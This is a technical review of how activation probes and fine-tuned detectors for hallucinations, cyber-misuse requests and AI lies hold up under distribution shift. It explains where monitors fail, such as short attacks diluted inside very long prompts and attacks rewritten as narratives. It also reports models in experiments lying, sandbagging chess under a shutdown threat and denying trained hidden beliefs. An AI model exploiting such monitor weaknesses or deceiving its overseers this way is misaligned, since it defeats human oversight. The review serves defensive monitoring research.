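HUQ-SATMD was the only existing method that beat the baseline on unseen datasets with Llama's short answers. It scored 0.59 in the leave-one-out setting, a lead of 0.02, which is small for a single seed. It also contains the baseline, because it combines sequence probability with a probe based on how far an answer's activations lie from the training examples. On Gemma it scored 0.59 against the baseline's 0.64, and on Llama it fell to −0.14 when trained on MedQUAD.

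#### Choosing the baseline

Stacey and colleagues chose sequence probability after comparing nine training-free methods on the same test datasets. This selection barely inflates the baseline's score on Llama, where three other methods scored 0.57 or 0.58. But perplexity, which also uses token probabilities but corrects for answer length, scored only 0.45. If perplexity had been the only baseline, the probe's score of 0.46 in the leave-one-out setting would have looked about equal to it.

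An even cruder baseline can nearly match a published detector. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. The rule flagged every response to one task, turning structured data into text, and no others. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.732 for a leading detector. It worked because 86% of the responses to that task contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks. As with the prompt-attack datasets that have a single class, a classifier can raise its score on RAGTruth by recognizing where an example came from.

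### When the baseline is at chance

On long answers, sequence probability has a PRR of −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma. A probe with a PRR of 0.04 would beat both scores but would hardly help an operator decide which answers to discard. It is therefore more useful to compare the probe's long-answer scores with zero, and most of its scores on unseen datasets are close to zero.

Probes designed for long answers did no better. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that its probes usually lose only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when applied to text from other models, but transfer between models doesn't imply transfer between tasks. In ProbeDrift, these probes averaged −0.02 on long answers, although Stacey and colleagues scored each answer as a whole and the probes were built to score individual names and facts.

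A trained probe can still be worthwhile under a moderate shift if the baseline is weak but the probe isn't. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models to judge their own programs, then predicted whether each judgement was right. The baseline was the probability the model assigned to its own yes-or-no answer. They chose every probe's layer without using data from the shifted test.

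With Qwen3-Coder, changing the programming language lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.761 to 0.668 and left the baseline at about 0.64. With gpt-oss, the probe fell from 0.774 to 0.668, but the baseline was only about 0.54. The probe still beat the baseline on both models, though only narrowly on Qwen3-Coder. When Campos and colleagues moved Qwen3-Coder's probe from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries, it scored 0.480, below the baseline's 0.552.

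Much of the probes' success came from identifying problems on which the model's judgement is unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the probes' AUROC after a change of language was about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder and 0.65 on gpt-oss. The probes can therefore help decide which problems need proper testing, but they are much less useful for picking the best of several programs for the same problem.

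### Choices that look equal before the shift

Stacey and colleagues varied one part of the probe at a time on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. These are average PRRs for Llama and Gemma:

| Probe | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, four-layer network | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, five-layer network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
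| Middle layer, linear, fitted by gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The gap between the middle and last layers grows from 0.06 on the same dataset to 0.30 on a different task. Part of that 0.30 is due to chance. The last-layer probe for Llama scored −0.33 on SciQ with the seed in the main results but averaged −0.02 over five seeds. Correcting for this would still leave a gap of about 0.25.

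The pooling rule is even harder to choose from source data. Across six language models, averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.59 on the same dataset, and reading only the last token scored 0.57. Both scored 0.27 in the leave-one-out setting, so even holding out whole datasets would have given a builder no reason to prefer one over the other. After training on a different task, however, averaging scored 0.20 and the last token scored 0.08.

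Middle layers probably do better because the last layer is specialized for predicting the next token, though ProbeDrift doesn't test this explanation. Validation on familiar data was a good way to choose a layer. In each of the six models, the layer with the best same-dataset score came within 0.03 of the best available leave-one-out score and within 0.09 of the best available different-task score. This comparison somewhat overstates how well validation works, because the same-dataset scores use labels from the datasets that serve as targets in the other settings.

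For other choices, the option that scored higher in validation did worse on a different task. This happened with the five-layer network compared with the linear probe, and with the last token compared with a randomly chosen token of the answer. The last token scored 0.57 in validation and 0.09 on a different task, while the random token scored 0.42 and 0.20.

A builder with only source data should therefore treat small differences in validation scores as ties, and break them by comparing the probes on a whole task held out from training. The builder can also sensibly adopt middle layers and averaging because they did well in ProbeDrift, but doing so means selecting on ProbeDrift's test datasets, so the final test needs different ones.

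### What counts as a correct answer

Stacey and colleagues trained and scored most of their probes with AlignScore, a language model that estimates whether a reference text supports an answer. They also tried GPT-5 as a judge, which scored each answer between 0 and 1. The choice of labels made little difference when training on short answers. When evaluated with AlignScore in the leave-one-out setting, probes trained on GPT-5's labels scored 0.56 and those trained on AlignScore's labels scored 0.52, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

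On PubMedQA, the choice changes the conclusion. These are the Llama probe's PRRs:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The probe seems to lose nearly all of its score in the leave-one-out setting when AlignScore is used throughout, but it keeps almost half when the judge is used throughout. With the judge, it also keeps two thirds of its score on a different task. The finding that probes fail on long answers therefore depends partly on how AlignScore grades long answers.

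It isn't clear which measure to trust. One of the researchers compared pairs of answers without seeing the automatic scores and kept 50 pairs per dataset in which they preferred one answer. On XSum, agreement with these preferences was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% intervals (0.04 to 0.56 and 0.30 to 0.74) overlap widely, and the check didn't include PubMedQA.

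An automatic measure can also favour one method over another. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of labelling error. Errors unrelated to a method's scores add noise without favouring any method, but when the same feature influences both the errors and the scores, the method's result is systematically too high or too low.

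Length is such a feature, because each extra token lowers the sequence probability, and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, tends to give longer answers lower scores. Sequence probability therefore looks more accurate than it is when it flags long answers that ROUGE-L wrongly marks down. Santilli and colleagues found that AlignScore didn't depend on length in this way, and that AlignScore and prompted judges agreed best with human judgments.

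ProbeDrift's results are consistent with this bias. On Llama's short answers, the baseline's PRR is 0.57 with AlignScore, 0.63 with ROUGE-L and 0.69 when only an exact match counts as correct. HUQ-SATMD slightly beats the baseline with AlignScore but falls slightly behind on the other two measures, scoring 0.60 and 0.66. In the leave-one-out setting, the simple probe trails the baseline by 0.11, 0.14 and 0.21 on the three measures.

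The probe might score higher with the judge than with AlignScore. On SciQ, the score of a probe trained on summaries rises from 0.35 with AlignScore to 0.63 with the judge. Researchers have to score both the probe and sequence probability with the same judge to find out whether the probe does better.

### What earlier papers had tested

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 earlier papers on supervised probes, 13 of which tested them out of distribution. No two used the same combination of test datasets. By their count, 54% tested only one kind of shift, although their table shows six of 13, or 46%. About 61% left out a strong supervised baseline, meaning a simple probe on a middle layer, and 46% left out a strong unsupervised baseline based on token probabilities.

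In seven papers, the proposed method beat every baseline tested out of distribution, but none of the seven included both strong baselines. The only paper that included both did not claim that its method beat every baseline. This could be a coincidence with so few papers, but a method can more easily beat every baseline when the strongest ones are missing.

Omitting the answer-probability baseline is sometimes reasonable. The survey includes McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations, but the probability of a model's answer doesn't measure how much is at stake. They instead compared their probes with prompted language models, which also need no training.

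Results under a mild shift can also support a true but narrow claim. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes for wrong answers lost less than 5% when moved between prompt settings on the same dataset.

### Falling back on the baseline

Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid that relies less on the probe as examples move away from the training data. They measure how far an example's activations lie from the training activations, allowing for how much the training data vary in each direction. They then convert this distance to a rank R between 0 and 1 among the training examples. The weight on sequence probability is

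W = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and W = 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the remaining 1 − W. An example with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. Any example farther out than half the training data gets its whole score from sequence probability.

On Llama's short answers, this hybrid back-off scored 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 in the leave-one-out setting. In the three more distant settings it scored 0.57, matching the baseline exactly, evidently because the distance measure classified nearly all those examples as unfamiliar. The hybrid's robustness therefore comes from switching off the probe, which itself generalized no better than before.

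The gain in the leave-one-out setting is less certain. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, one of the test datasets, to choose between two versions of the method. Without SciQ, the method scores 0.59 and the baseline 0.57. On Gemma, the hybrid scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.64. The idea of falling back on sequence probability also came from its success on these datasets, so a clean test would need new ones.

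The hybrid method converts both uncertainty scores to ranks within the whole test set. A monitor that scores answers as they arrive can't do this and would have to rank each answer against a stored sample instead. On long answers, the hybrid relies on a baseline that itself performs at chance. Its PRR on Llama was 0.20 on the same dataset, where the probe alone scored 0.32, and between −0.01 and 0.03 everywhere else.

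## Gemini's cyber-misuse probes: seeds, thresholds and unseen formats

A deployed monitor may receive inputs in formats absent from its training data, such as a short request for an attack inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on such inputs in the research that informed Gemini's misuse probes. Their probes read activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The task is difficult because people defending computer systems ask many similar questions.

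### Which data the probes had seen

The study uses nine kinds of data, four of which appear only in the test:

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless coding requests in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
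| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks applied | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks rewritten as narratives | No | No | Yes |

Short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long harmless prompts average more than 900,000. An appendix lists validation examples for the long prompts, jailbreaks and narratives, which conflicts with this design. If those examples helped set thresholds, the formats were not fully unseen.

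The harmless prompts in validation also differ from those in the test. Both sets come from the same Google product, while the training traffic comes from another, but validation contains only non-coding prompts and the test only coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues separated them this way to avoid setting thresholds on the test distribution. If validation had included coding prompts from the same product, they could have set the threshold just above those prompts' usual scores, and the measured false-alarm rate would have understated the rate on other traffic.

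The separation is only partial, because validation and test share a product. The paper also describes no comparable difference between the short attacks in the three splits. The test therefore gives stronger evidence about false alarms on new traffic than about short attacks from a new source.

### Weighting false alarms against missed attacks

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error on the validation data. They used the same weights to summarize the test results. The totals in their results table fit this formula:

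E = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57

F is the average false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts, H is the average false-alarm rate on harmless prompts about security, and M is the average share of attacks missed. Each average gives every dataset in its group equal weight, whatever its size.

Validation has no harmless security prompts, so there the error reduces to (50F + 5M)/55. Suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1.0% and misses 6%. Their errors are

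(50 × 0.2 + 5 × 12) / 55 = 1.27%

(50 × 1.0 + 5 × 6) / 55 = 1.45%

The builder would keep the higher threshold, even though it misses twice as many attacks. If misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the lower threshold would be better, with an average error rate of 3.5% compared with 6.1%. Giving false alarms more weight makes sense when attacks are rare. In a million conversations containing 100 attacks, the lower threshold would catch six more attacks but raise about 8,000 more false alarms.

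The weights also affect whether probes beat language models. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. With the first weights, the probe they selected had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both prompted as classifiers. The final weights reversed the order, with errors of 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Pro and 2.64% for the probe. A probe's threshold can be adjusted when the weights change, but the prompted models gave only a yes-or-no verdict. If the missed attacks that prompted the change were in the test data, the weights depended partly on that data.

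In Kramár and colleagues' results table, one variant of the selected probe has an error of 2.50% and beats only the smallest language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%. In the text, however, they state that this variant outperforms all the language models. The probes' advantage is their cost, which they put at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models'.

### Short attacks in long prompts

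A test on short attacks would have shown only modest differences between the main types of probe. On long attacks, two of them failed almost completely. These are error rates in percent:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 |
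| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 |
| Maximum over single tokens, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 | 38.52 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |

The selected probe's miss rate is consistent with seven misses among 231 long attacks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 6%. The top of that range is far below the other two probes' rates.

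#### Why averaging fails

Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10, and every harmless token scores −1. If the prompt also has 100 harmless tokens, its mean score is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack raises the mean only from −1 to about −0.999, so no useful threshold can separate that prompt from a harmless one.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still dilutes the attack. If each attack token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one, the attack gets 99% of the total weight in the short prompt and less than 2% in the long one, so the score falls from 9.9 to −0.8. According to the paper's text, the attention probe has trouble with long prompts because of false alarms. In the results table, however, it has no false alarms on them and misses most of the attacks.

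The selected probe uses windows of ten tokens, building on the rolling means that McKenzie and colleagues had tried. For the window ending at token t, each of its ten attention heads calculates

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens in the window. The head then takes the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt. In the example, a window inside the attack scores 10 however much harmless text surrounds it.

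Taking the maximum score across windows instead risks false alarms, because each extra window is another chance for one. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would be flagged 59% of the time. The 20-head probe that took the maximum over single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Averaging scores within each window helps by reducing the effect of isolated high scores.

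#### Dilution in other detectors

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effect of dilution from that of length. They placed short harmful passages among harmless Wikipedia text and tested whether 15 text-based safety classifiers detected them. The average detection rate fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at about 32,000 words. When they filled the same space by repeating the harmful passage, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss, although length had some effect of its own.

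*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports a similar remedy for another activation-based detector. Scoring windows separately improved the ranking of harmful prompts the most. On long inputs, averaging the two highest window scores worked better than using only the highest.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem for Gemini's attention probe, cutting its misses to 1.34%. But training cost 22 times as much, and long prompts were then no longer an unseen format. The windowed probe avoided most of that cost, but it didn't generalize to every new format, missing 42% of attacks rewritten as narratives. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation, a format that made up only 41 of the 3,175 training examples.

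### Choosing one of 100 seeds

A random seed determines a probe's starting weights, so two training runs on the same data can produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. To measure the benefit, they compared its test error with that of the seed in the middle of the validation ranking. These are some of the test errors, written as fractions:

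| Probe | Middle seed on validation | Best seed on validation | Best seed on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Selected probe | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

AlphaEvolve is a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, and the row labeled with its name is for a probe it designed.

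Across ten architectures, choosing the seed by validation reduced test error by 0.008 on average, but the median reduction was 0.003. Two unstable probes account for about 70% of the total reduction. Changing the architecture reduced error more, from 0.064 for the linear probe to 0.025 for the best architecture according to the paper's text, although the lowest error for a median seed in its detailed results is 0.027.

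That comparison probably makes the new architectures look somewhat better than they are, because the linear baseline was poorly trained. On a separate set of ordinary classification tasks, the same training setup gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes. Better training might reduce the linear probe's other errors, but averaging would still dilute long attacks. The selected architecture's median-seed error was 0.011 lower than the attention probe's.

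The last column of the table shows oracle selection, which chooses seeds by test error. It would have produced an average gain of about 0.021 instead of 0.008. The attention probe's error would have fallen to 0.018, below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.020, and at least two other architectures would also have beaten Flash. No probe in the study beat Flash when seeds were chosen using validation data. Reporting the best of 100 runs on the test data could therefore have reversed the conclusion about probes and language models without any change in training method.

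#### The best-of-100 comparison

Kramár and colleagues also asked how often one architecture would beat another if someone repeated the whole procedure of training 100 seeds and keeping the best on validation. They estimated this with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing results. For each architecture, the basic procedure is:

1. Draw 100 seeds at random from the 100 trained ones, allowing repeats.
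2. Keep the drawn seed with the lowest validation error.
3. Record that seed's test error.

Repeating this many times gives a distribution of test errors for each architecture. The selected probe beat the attention probe in more than 99.6% of comparisons and the linear probes in all of them. It beat AlphaEvolve's probe in only 51%, which is no reason to prefer either one.

This comparison is fairer than one between two individual training runs because it includes the selection step. But the seed with the lowest validation error appears in 63% of draws (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and at least one of the best five appears in 99%, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the test errors of about five seeds per architecture. Kramár and colleagues recognize this problem when calculating error bars for individual probes, and smooth the distribution before drawing from it.

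The bootstrap also keeps the test prompts fixed, so the 99.6% describes what would probably happen with new seeds on the same test data. It doesn't include uncertainty about new prompts or formats.

### Choices that used the test data

Kramár and colleagues chose their probe after comparing architectures on the test data. This probably inflated its score very little, because they didn't choose the probe with the lowest error. Two other probes trained only on short prompts had errors of 2.50% and 2.53%, compared with 2.64% for the chosen one. They didn't choose the 2.50% probe because its results varied more between seeds.

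Long prompts influenced the design more directly. Kramár and colleagues developed probes based on maxima because existing ones failed on long prompts. They fitted the selected probe's weights without any long prompts, so its 3.03% miss rate is good evidence that weights learned from short prompts can work on long ones. It is weaker evidence that the team could design a probe for a format they hadn't yet examined.

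AlphaEvolve's search also used long-context evaluation data to score candidate architectures. The researchers later retrained the resulting designs on the final training data, and they argue that strong results on other datasets make serious contamination unlikely. But those datasets have the same distribution in training and test, and the ordinary attention probe also does very well on them, so we can't tell from these results whether the search tuned the design to long prompts.

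#### Combining a probe with a language model

Like the combinations that McKenzie and colleagues tested, a cascade sends uncertain cases to a language model. It accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only those in between. Kramár and colleagues report that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. An improvement is plausible because the two make different mistakes. Flash missed 8.7% of jailbreaks and the probe 2.4%, but the probe missed twice as many narrative attacks as Flash.

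Kramár and colleagues write in their method section that they set the thresholds on validation data, but in discussing the results they say they made the curves of cost against error by trying thresholds on the test data. They defend this by arguing that they varied only one parameter.

Few parameters do limit how closely a method can fit random errors, and tens of thousands of test prompts help too. But the cascade has two thresholds, and the curve keeps the best pair at each cost. Some of the small datasets also carry a lot of weight. There are 812 long harmless prompts, and a false alarm on just one of them raises the weighted error by

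(50/57) × ½ × (1/812) = 0.054 percentage points

Two such prompts account for the whole difference between the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's, so moving a threshold past a few prompts can visibly improve the curve.

The number of parameters also doesn't affect the larger problem, which is that the test scores show where long prompts and jailbreaks fall relative to the thresholds. An operator facing a new format wouldn't have that information. The curves therefore show what a cascade could achieve with well-placed thresholds, and their best points are oracle results.

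Alfano, Stein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) with a single probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, then left them unchanged. The probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in an outside collection of real coding work and 5.73% of harmless security requests from another benchmark. Resetting the thresholds for each dataset would have hidden this tenfold difference.

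### Several test sets from the same attacks

Some of the nine test sets share prompts. Kramár and colleagues made the jailbreaks and narratives by altering the short attacks in the test set, and the long harmless prompts by adding code to short harmless test prompts. The short attacks, jailbreaks and narratives therefore cover the same underlying requests, so good results on all three are not independent confirmations.

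The reuse also helps by keeping the requests nearly constant while the format changes. The selected probe missed 8.58% of the short attacks but 42.46% of the narratives made from them. Differences in the requests can't easily explain that gap, so the narrative format is the likely cause.

Reusing attacks makes the evidence look larger than it is. The test has 17,108 jailbreak prompts but at most 918 underlying short attacks. If a probe always missed either every version of an attack or none, the jailbreak set would contain no more information than 918 independent prompts. The standard error of the probe's miss rate would then be more than four times as large as it would be with 17,108 independent prompts. The error bars for Gemini as a classifier are calculated as if all test prompts were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

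A better bootstrap would resample the underlying attacks and keep all versions of each attack together. Alfano and colleagues did the equivalent in their main test by resampling 3,619 groups of related conversations instead of individual conversations.

Reused prompts are a more serious problem when they appear in both the training and test data. Kramár and colleagues checked their long attacks for requests that also appeared in the short training data. They removed the 1,711 of 2,147 attacks that matched (about 80%), leaving 436. Keeping them would have caused the same kind of leak as the reused digits in Rotated MNIST.

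## Lie detectors tested on unseen kinds of lie, and the reliability of labels

Holding out a whole kind of lie from training is usually a harder test than holding out one dataset, and it requires labels that mean the same thing for every kind. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half.

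These detectors are fine-tuned versions of the language model Gemma-3, not activation probes. Each reads a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answers A for yes or B for no. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Hopkins and colleagues therefore limit their negative result to fine-tuning on model outputs, and suggest that methods based on internal representations may do better. The detectors' scores don't estimate how well a probe would transfer, but testing a probe on unseen kinds of lie requires the same sort of labels and split, and the probe can learn the same shortcuts.

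### How a response came to count as a lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a prompt threatens a chess-playing model with shutdown if its rating gets too high, and the model picks a worse move. In another, a star marks a wrong answer, and the model chooses that answer but justifies it without mentioning the star. The basic labelling procedure had four steps:

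1. Ask the model a question neutrally and record its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role or a threat.
3. If the two answers conflict, treat the second as a possible lie.
4. Show GPT-5 the transcript and the correct answer, and let it decide.

About 25% of labels changed at the last step. For self-sycophancy, where a model favours statements presented as its own, 46% changed.

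A contradiction isn't enough to identify a lie, because models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions again after the user expresses an opinion, and 120 answers move towards that opinion while 100 move away from it. Most of the 120 changes are probably random, but a rule based on contradiction alone would label them all as lies. Hopkins and colleagues saw random changes in both directions, and GPT-5 often classified the supposed sycophancy as not lying. Asking each question several times without the user's opinion would remove many of these cases before they reach a judge.

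The judge also used a broader definition of lying than the researchers started from. They define a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. GPT-5 was told to count exaggeration, evasion, omission and true but misleading statements as well, and not to infer intent. A perfect detector of known falsehoods would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

### Scores on the held-out types

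| Detector | Lies it was tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 before fine-tuning | Types used for training | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | Types used for training | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | Held-out types | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | Its own lies | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Fine-tuning barely beat prompting the same model on the held-out types of lie. Most of the gain came within the first 400 training examples, and combining more datasets didn't improve transfer. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' study of truth probes, by contrast, training on more varied tasks raised accuracy on unseen tasks.

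The larger model's lead is less clear than it looks in the table. Hopkins and colleagues describe Qwen3-235B as identifying its own deceptions, so it and Gemma judged different transcripts. In the debate setting, the system prompt tells the model to lie, so the lie is obvious to any monitor that can read the prompt. Three of the four detector prompts also included definitions of lying similar to those GPT-5 had used to make the labels, so a high score may partly reflect the detector and GPT-5 applying similar definitions.

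A prompted model can do better than chance at detecting lies without any evidence in the reply. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this after entering a lie-detection contest in 2026. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply claiming not to know the answer. Three judge models still distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. This can be useful to an operator, but it wouldn't help detect a lie about a model's private goals.

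Results also differ widely between held-out types, which the average does not show. Detectors trained on other types almost completely failed on sandbagging. But training on one kind of claimed inability, involving ASCII text, transferred well to deliberately bad chess. If one of these two settings is in the training half and the other is in the test half, the test includes a setting similar to one the detector was trained on. Twelve settings can be divided into a training half and a test half in 924 ways, and the score may depend heavily on which division the researchers use. A stricter test would hold out every setting that involves claimed inability, as Fomin held out whole categories of prompt attack.

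### How much wrong labels can lower a score

Suppose a share a of the examples labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. If these errors are unrelated to anything the detector reads, and its AUROC on correct labels would be A, then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

A perfect detector has A = 1 and scores 1 − (a + b)/2. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 0.75, the highest score the fine-tuned detectors reached on held-out types of lie.

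Label errors are not a good explanation for the poor transfer, though. GPT-5 changed 25% of the labels, but that is not the share that remained wrong. The detectors also reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they had trained on. If that score comes from new examples, a + b can't be much above 0.1 for random errors. With the same error rate on the held-out types, a measured AUROC of 0.75 would correspond to a true value of about 0.78, so random errors would account for only 0.03 of the loss.

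Label errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because a detector can learn them. If the labels treat every agreement with the user as a lie, a detector of agreement will score very well on sycophancy and fail elsewhere. One of the researchers labelled 65 examples from seven categories by hand, and GPT-5's labels matched on 53 (82%). If the other 18% were random errors, a detector could hardly score above 0.82 on balanced data with these labels. The sample is small and may not match the training data, but a score of 0.95 suggests that the detectors learned some of the patterns in GPT-5's labelling errors.

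The researchers used the same 65 examples to help choose GPT-5 as the judge, although GPT-4o agreed with the annotator on 51 of them, only two fewer than GPT-5. Agreement varied from 10 out of 10 on sycophancy to 6 out of 10 on games. The check included no examples of self-sycophancy, where nearly half the labels had changed. It also used only one annotator, unlike McKenzie and colleagues' check, so we can't tell whether the disagreements arose because GPT-5 was wrong or because the cases were ambiguous.

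### Activation-based detectors on Liars' Bench and on trained lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on lies that models tell because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained them to tell. According to the summary in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), activation probes and a classifier that uses a model's answers to unrelated questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so chance is 0.5.

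Liars' Bench isn't equally hard throughout. Natarajan and colleagues found their baseline probe nearly perfect on a game from the benchmark. EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide collection of deception datasets that included examples from Liars' Bench. Every probe did very well on at least one dataset and gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one other.

Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. In its Harm Pressure data, a model answers a question about hazardous knowledge correctly when the wording is neutral, then incorrectly when the prompt makes a correct answer look harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers, and it disagreed with 13% of them in examples labelled honest and 34% in examples labelled as lies. If every disagreement meant a wrong lie label, and the errors were random, a perfect detector would score only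 0.77. The real effect may be smaller, because a model that believes a wrong answer still contradicts itself when it gives a different one under pressure.

#### Checking the belief as well as the answer

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden behaviours and looked for better evidence that the models were lying. One model acts as if the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates a first-person sentence into French, it uses feminine forms such as "allée". This is more convincing than a contradiction between two answers, because the model uses the information it claims not to have.

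On new tasks of this kind, their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the intended gender in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%. The male version from Liars' Bench did so in 49%. Even a model that fully holds the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because many of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't reveal a gender.

They then compared detectors on lies told in response to prompts and on the trained models' denials. These are medians:

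| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues chose layers and other settings using separate examples from the same prompted collection, so the prompted scores aren't clean estimates for an unseen domain. Part of the drop may come from choosing settings that suited the prompted lies. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but very different balanced accuracies, and thresholds explain much of that difference. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold in the table to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions. A detector that flags 1% of honest answers and catches 5% of lies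 has a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

They also found that the code released with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe set the probe's threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on roleplay from 96% to 73.2%.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They acknowledge that proving a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so their test favours lies that some method can detect.

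### Strategic deception, reflexes and changed beliefs

Even an accurate label for a false statement may not identify the behaviour that safety researchers care about. Smith and colleagues distinguish strategic deception from conditioned responses that merely have a deceptive effect. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Watching it once can't show which explanation is right, but changing what the owner seems to believe might. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, a learned response is more likely.

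The same ambiguity affects several of Hopkins and colleagues' settings. A model that gives in to a user's opinion may be responding to a cue without trying to mislead anyone. A model that follows the star may not have access to the reason for its choice, so its explanation would be a mistake rather than a lie. Hopkins and colleagues suggest both as possible reasons for the failed transfer, but they didn't test either inside the model.

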